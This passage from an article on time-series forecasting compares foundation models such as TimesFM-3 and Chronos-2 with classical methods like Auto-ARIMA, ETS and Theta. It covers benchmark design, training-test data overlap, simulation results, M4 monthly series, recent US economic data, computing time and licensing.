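To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the classical methods at most the last 1,000 observations and allowed no season longer than 200 observations. In five-minute data, 1,000 observations cover about three and a half days, and the daily cycle is 288 observations long, which exceeds the season limit. Thirteen tasks use data recorded every minute or every five minutes. Auto-ARIMA exceeded a six-hour time limit on four tasks and received the seasonal naive forecast's score for them.

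The data in fev-bench also differ from M4's. Only 17 of its 100 tasks are yearly, quarterly or monthly, compared with 95% of M4's series. The benchmark is good evidence for foundation models at a hospital or power company with years of hourly records, but much weaker evidence for using them to forecast monthly sales. Several of the benchmark's developers also built Chronos-2, although they publish the code and raw results.

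### Contamination

A model's score is weak evidence of its forecasting ability if the model trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets that the developers of 22 foundation models had used for training or testing. Only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. Testing on any of the others gives at least one model an unfair advantage.

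Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because the same dataset can have several names. One dataset of electricity use is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another. Data on Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and to test Chronos and TimesFM, which had not been trained on it.

GIFT-Eval compared two versions of the Moirai model, one of which had trained on 0.1% of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 percentage points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The gap was 34 points for the largest model and 4 for the smallest. These figures are rough, because the two versions' training data also differed in other ways. Meyer and colleagues' summary table of the results also repeats a block of figures for two different traffic datasets, which looks like a copying error.

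Information can also leak from other series that cover the same dates, as Castle and colleagues warned about M4. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer to forecast the S&P 500 share index's 2020 values, leaving that index out of the training data. When the training data for seven other stock indices stopped in December 2019, the average error up to 1 May was 217 index points. When the data continued through the crash to December 2020, the error was 190. The extra information came from fewer than 1% of the training observations. However, two of the ten runs did worse with it, and after 1 May the two versions were equally accurate on average.

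Both leaderboards depend on developers to disclose what they trained on. IBM Research, for example, announced that one of its models led GIFT-Eval among "zero-shot, replicable, models without data leakage". The fev-bench organisers replace a model's results on overlapping tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt. When they instead dropped the ten tasks with reported overlaps and one model that had too many, the ranking stayed the same. But they don't count training on the same data at another frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly series, as an overlap. Meyer and colleagues argue that this is leakage too, because the two versions share trends and seasonal patterns.

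Meyer and colleagues want test data that are new and date from after every model's training period. Researchers can get these by waiting for new observations. Simulated series are also new to the model, but they have no real dates.

### Nine simulated processes

Ebrahim and colleagues used both approaches. For the simulation, they generated series from nine processes with known formulas. Four were ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal, and a fifth was a seasonal exponential smoothing process. The other four were a level that jumps, growth that flattens out, sales with many zeros, and an autoregressive series with changing volatility. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 steps.

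For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided every method's average MASE by that of the most accurate method. The table shows each method's highest (worst) ratio.

| Method | Worst error as a multiple of the best method's |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and Auto-ARIMA | 3.00 |
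| Chronos-Bolt | 3.06 |
| ETS | 3.50 |
| Comb | 4.45 |
| Theta | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.70 |

Of all the methods tested, including four other foundation models, only TimesFM-3 never failed badly. It was significantly better than Auto-ARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9, with no clear difference in the other 16. It beat Comb in all 29 combinations where the two differed significantly, and it beat the average of three classical methods in 27 out of 30.

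The typical gap between TimesFM-3 and Auto-ARIMA was small. In the median combination, TimesFM-3's error was 0.8% above the best method's and Auto-ARIMA's was 3.2% above it.

### Why the classical methods failed

Most of the large failures came from the seasonal process ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)₁₂, where the yearly pattern gradually changes. The table gives the average MASE of five methods on this process.

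| Observations | TimesFM-3 | Auto-ARIMA | ETS | Theta | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.32 | 2.28 | 3.60 | 4.15 | 1.03 |
| 48 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 1.02 |
| 96 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 4.16 | 1.05 |

With 24 observations, Auto-ARIMA never chose a seasonal model and ETS did so for only 8.5% of these series, so their forecasts had no proper yearly pattern. ETS did poorly even on series generated by an exponential smoothing process, with a MASE of 3.03 compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem because it has no parameters to estimate and needs only one year of data.

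With at least 48 observations, Auto-ARIMA detected the seasonality and its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Part of this advantage might come from Auto-ARIMA being given the season length of 12 periods. But when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input, it became less accurate in seven of eight tests.

Theta got worse as the history grew from 48 to 200 observations. Its seasonal indices are fixed, so after 200 months they reflect the seasonal pattern from about eight years earlier. Comb failed on these series for the same reason.

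The ETS error of 2.41 at 96 observations comes from a software fault. StatsForecast's fitting routine estimated a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, which keeps the seasonal pattern almost fixed. R's version estimated a much higher value and had a MASE of 1.04 on the same series. TimesFM-3 leads by 53% here when compared only with StatsForecast's ETS, but R's ETS was more accurate than TimesFM-3.

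On short non-seasonal series, Auto-ARIMA lost accuracy mainly by choosing the wrong orders. For a first-order autoregressive process with 24 observations, its MASE was 1.49, compared with 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.35 for an ARIMA model given the correct orders. ARIMA with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with ARIMA processes. Forecasters don't know the true orders, so TimesFM-3 has a real advantage on such series, but the advantage comes from avoiding a difficult choice rather than from being a better model than ARIMA.

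On the series with many zeros, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. But always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE, because absolute error tends to be low for such forecasts on these series. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the forecast instead of the median, its squared error was about the same as that of the historical mean.

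### How far the simulation can be trusted

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods and tests before running any forecasts, but they chose the worst-case comparison after seeing the results. That comparison also depends heavily on the seasonal naive forecast, which was given the true season length. In a follow-up with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality first. The test needs three cycles, so with 24 observations the seasonal naive forecast became the plain naive forecast, and its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process rose from 1.09 to 4.26. Auto-ARIMA's own forecasts on that process hadn't improved, but its worst multiple fell from 2.12 to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, because the forecast it was compared with had got worse.

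TimesFM-3 can't have trained on these exact simulated series, but some of its artificial training data may come from similar processes. The simulated series also only partly resemble real ones. By four measures of trend, seasonality and predictability, the main simulation covered 48.5% of a sample of M4's monthly series, and the version with random parameters covered 75.8%. But knowing which method won on similar simulated series was practically no help in predicting whether TimesFM-3 or Auto-ARIMA would win on a given M4 series.

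When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a smaller worst multiple than Auto-ARIMA only up to step 24. From step 25 to 48, TimesFM-3's worst multiple was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for Auto-ARIMA, although TimesFM-3 remained slightly closer to the best method in the median combination.

These figures leave out the process whose growth flattens, on which the foundation models did much worse. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began. Over the 48 steps, MASE was 1.11 for the naive forecast, 2.51 for Auto-ARIMA and 8.37 for TimesFM-3, whose forecasts fell to an average of 128 by the last step. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 also forecast a decline, and nobody knows why. A forecaster who uses these models for more than two years of monthly data should at least check the forecasts against the latest level of the series.

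### M4's monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues also scored the foundation models on 1,000 of M4's monthly series, over the same 18 months that M4 entrants had to forecast.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid (first in M4) | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Median of four classical methods (sixth in M4) | 0.858 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and Auto-ARIMA | 0.868 |
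| Auto-ARIMA | 0.891 |
| ETS | 0.900 |
| Comb | 0.911 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

TimesFM-3 beats Comb by 5% and Theta by 7%, so both are now weak benchmarks for a new method on data like these. It beats the average of three classical methods by less than 1%, and a rank-based test found no significant difference between the two.

On fev-bench, Chronos-2 beat the median of four classical methods by 23% in MASE. On these monthly series the two are nearly equal, at 0.917 and 0.916. The limits on history and season length don't matter for monthly data, and there is no extra information to use. This suggests that a foundation model's lead depends at least as much on the data as on the model.

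Every series in the sample had at least 120 observations before the test period, and the median was 281. To test the effect of a shorter history, Ebrahim and colleagues gave each method only the most recent of these observations. The table shows the average MASE.

| Months of history | TimesFM-3 | Average of three classical methods | Auto-ARIMA | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.046 | 1.096 | 1.175 | 1.150 |
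| 48 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 1.019 | 1.011 |
| 96 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 1.003 |
| Full | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 1.006 |

With two years of data, TimesFM-3 leads the classical average by 5% and Auto-ARIMA by 11%. With four years, it no longer leads the average. This agrees with the simulation, where two seasonal cycles were too few for the automatic methods. However, Ebrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the differences at two years were significant.

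Contamination could have helped the foundation models on M4. According to Google's documentation, TimesFM-3's real training data exclude the monthly M4 series, but its artificial training data are undocumented. Amazon trained the original Chronos models on those series up to the start of the test period. The top M4 entries, FFORMA and Smyl's hybrid, also had an advantage because they were trained on M4's series.

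### Economic data from 2025 and 2026

Testing on recent data is the best protection against contamination. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, using data from the previous 20 years. The documented training data for TimesFM-3 end in November 2023.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
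| Average of Theta, ETS and Auto-ARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| Theta | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

Auto-ARIMA had the lowest mean error, but TimesFM-3 differed significantly only from the seasonal naive forecast, which it beat. TimesFM-3 had a median error close to Auto-ARIMA's, but a few large misses raised its mean error. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. Damping and Theta's halved slope are meant to prevent this kind of error.

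TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the test period, so the first months may not be entirely new to them. From November 2025, after every model except TimesFM-3 had been released, Auto-ARIMA still had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.722, compared with 0.857 for TimesFM-3.

This test covers one country over one 18-month period. Its 101 series were exposed to the same economic shocks, so they provide less evidence than 101 unrelated series would. The test shows that a foundation model's lead on a leaderboard can disappear on new monthly data, but not that Auto-ARIMA is generally better.

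### When do foundation models pay off?

Jerome and Simon (July 2026) measured how many observations a classical method needs to catch up with a foundation model in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off*. For each of 30 datasets, they compared the most accurate of six older foundation models, including Chronos-Bolt, with the best of four alternatives: the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, Auto-ARIMA and boosted trees. They fitted the alternatives to between 2% and 100% of the training data.

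The foundation model won on 16 datasets, however much data the alternatives had. On six others, mostly smooth series such as exchange rates, a classical method was ahead with 5% of the data or less. On the remaining eight, an alternative needed at least 20% of the data to catch up. The table gives examples.

| Dataset | Training observations | Best foundation model, MASE | Best alternative, MASE | Observations needed to catch up |
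|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 227 | 0.51 | 0.68 (ETS) | Never caught up |
| Hourly electricity use | 15,782 | 0.37 | 0.45 (seasonal naive) | Never caught up |
| Daily exchange rates | 4,552 | 1.74 | 1.62 (seasonal naive) | 91 |
| M3 monthly | 49 | 2.06 | 0.60 (Auto-ARIMA) | 24 |

Jerome and Simon recommend a foundation model for seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations, at least until more history accumulates. On the ten datasets that fit this description, no alternative beat it with less than 20% of the history. But on six of them, that was too little history to fit the alternatives, so the foundation model won by default. With the full history, it was still best on six of the ten.

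They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a foundation model further on the user's own data. Their main version improved accuracy by more than 5% on three datasets and reduced it by more than 5% on 11. The error rose most on the M4 weekly data, by 52%.

The setup favours the foundation models in several ways. ETS and Auto-ARIMA were fitted to at most 200 observations and could use a season of at most 24 periods, so for weekly flu data with a yearly cycle they used a season of 24 weeks instead of 52. The foundation model won on that dataset and on two with a daily cycle of 96 observations. The comparison left out Theta and averages of classical methods. Developers have also used the hourly electricity data for training.

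Each large collection was also reduced to one series, made by averaging up to 50, 100 or 200 others. The "M3 monthly" result therefore comes from a single averaged series, and Auto-ARIMA's very large win there is no better evidence than a win on any other single series.

### Computing time and licences

Foundation models are no longer slow to use. On Ebrahim and colleagues' computer, TimesFM-3 took 25 milliseconds per series on an ordinary graphics card and 47 on the main processor. At the graphics card's speed, a dataset the size of M4 would take about 40 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Theta and 66 hours for Auto-ARIMA. These times exclude training, which is by far the most expensive part but which the developer has already paid for.

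Licensing may matter more to a business than speed. Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only, so a company would need a separate agreement. The licences for TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 allow commercial use, but in the simulation these models' worst failures were about as bad as Auto-ARIMA's or worse.
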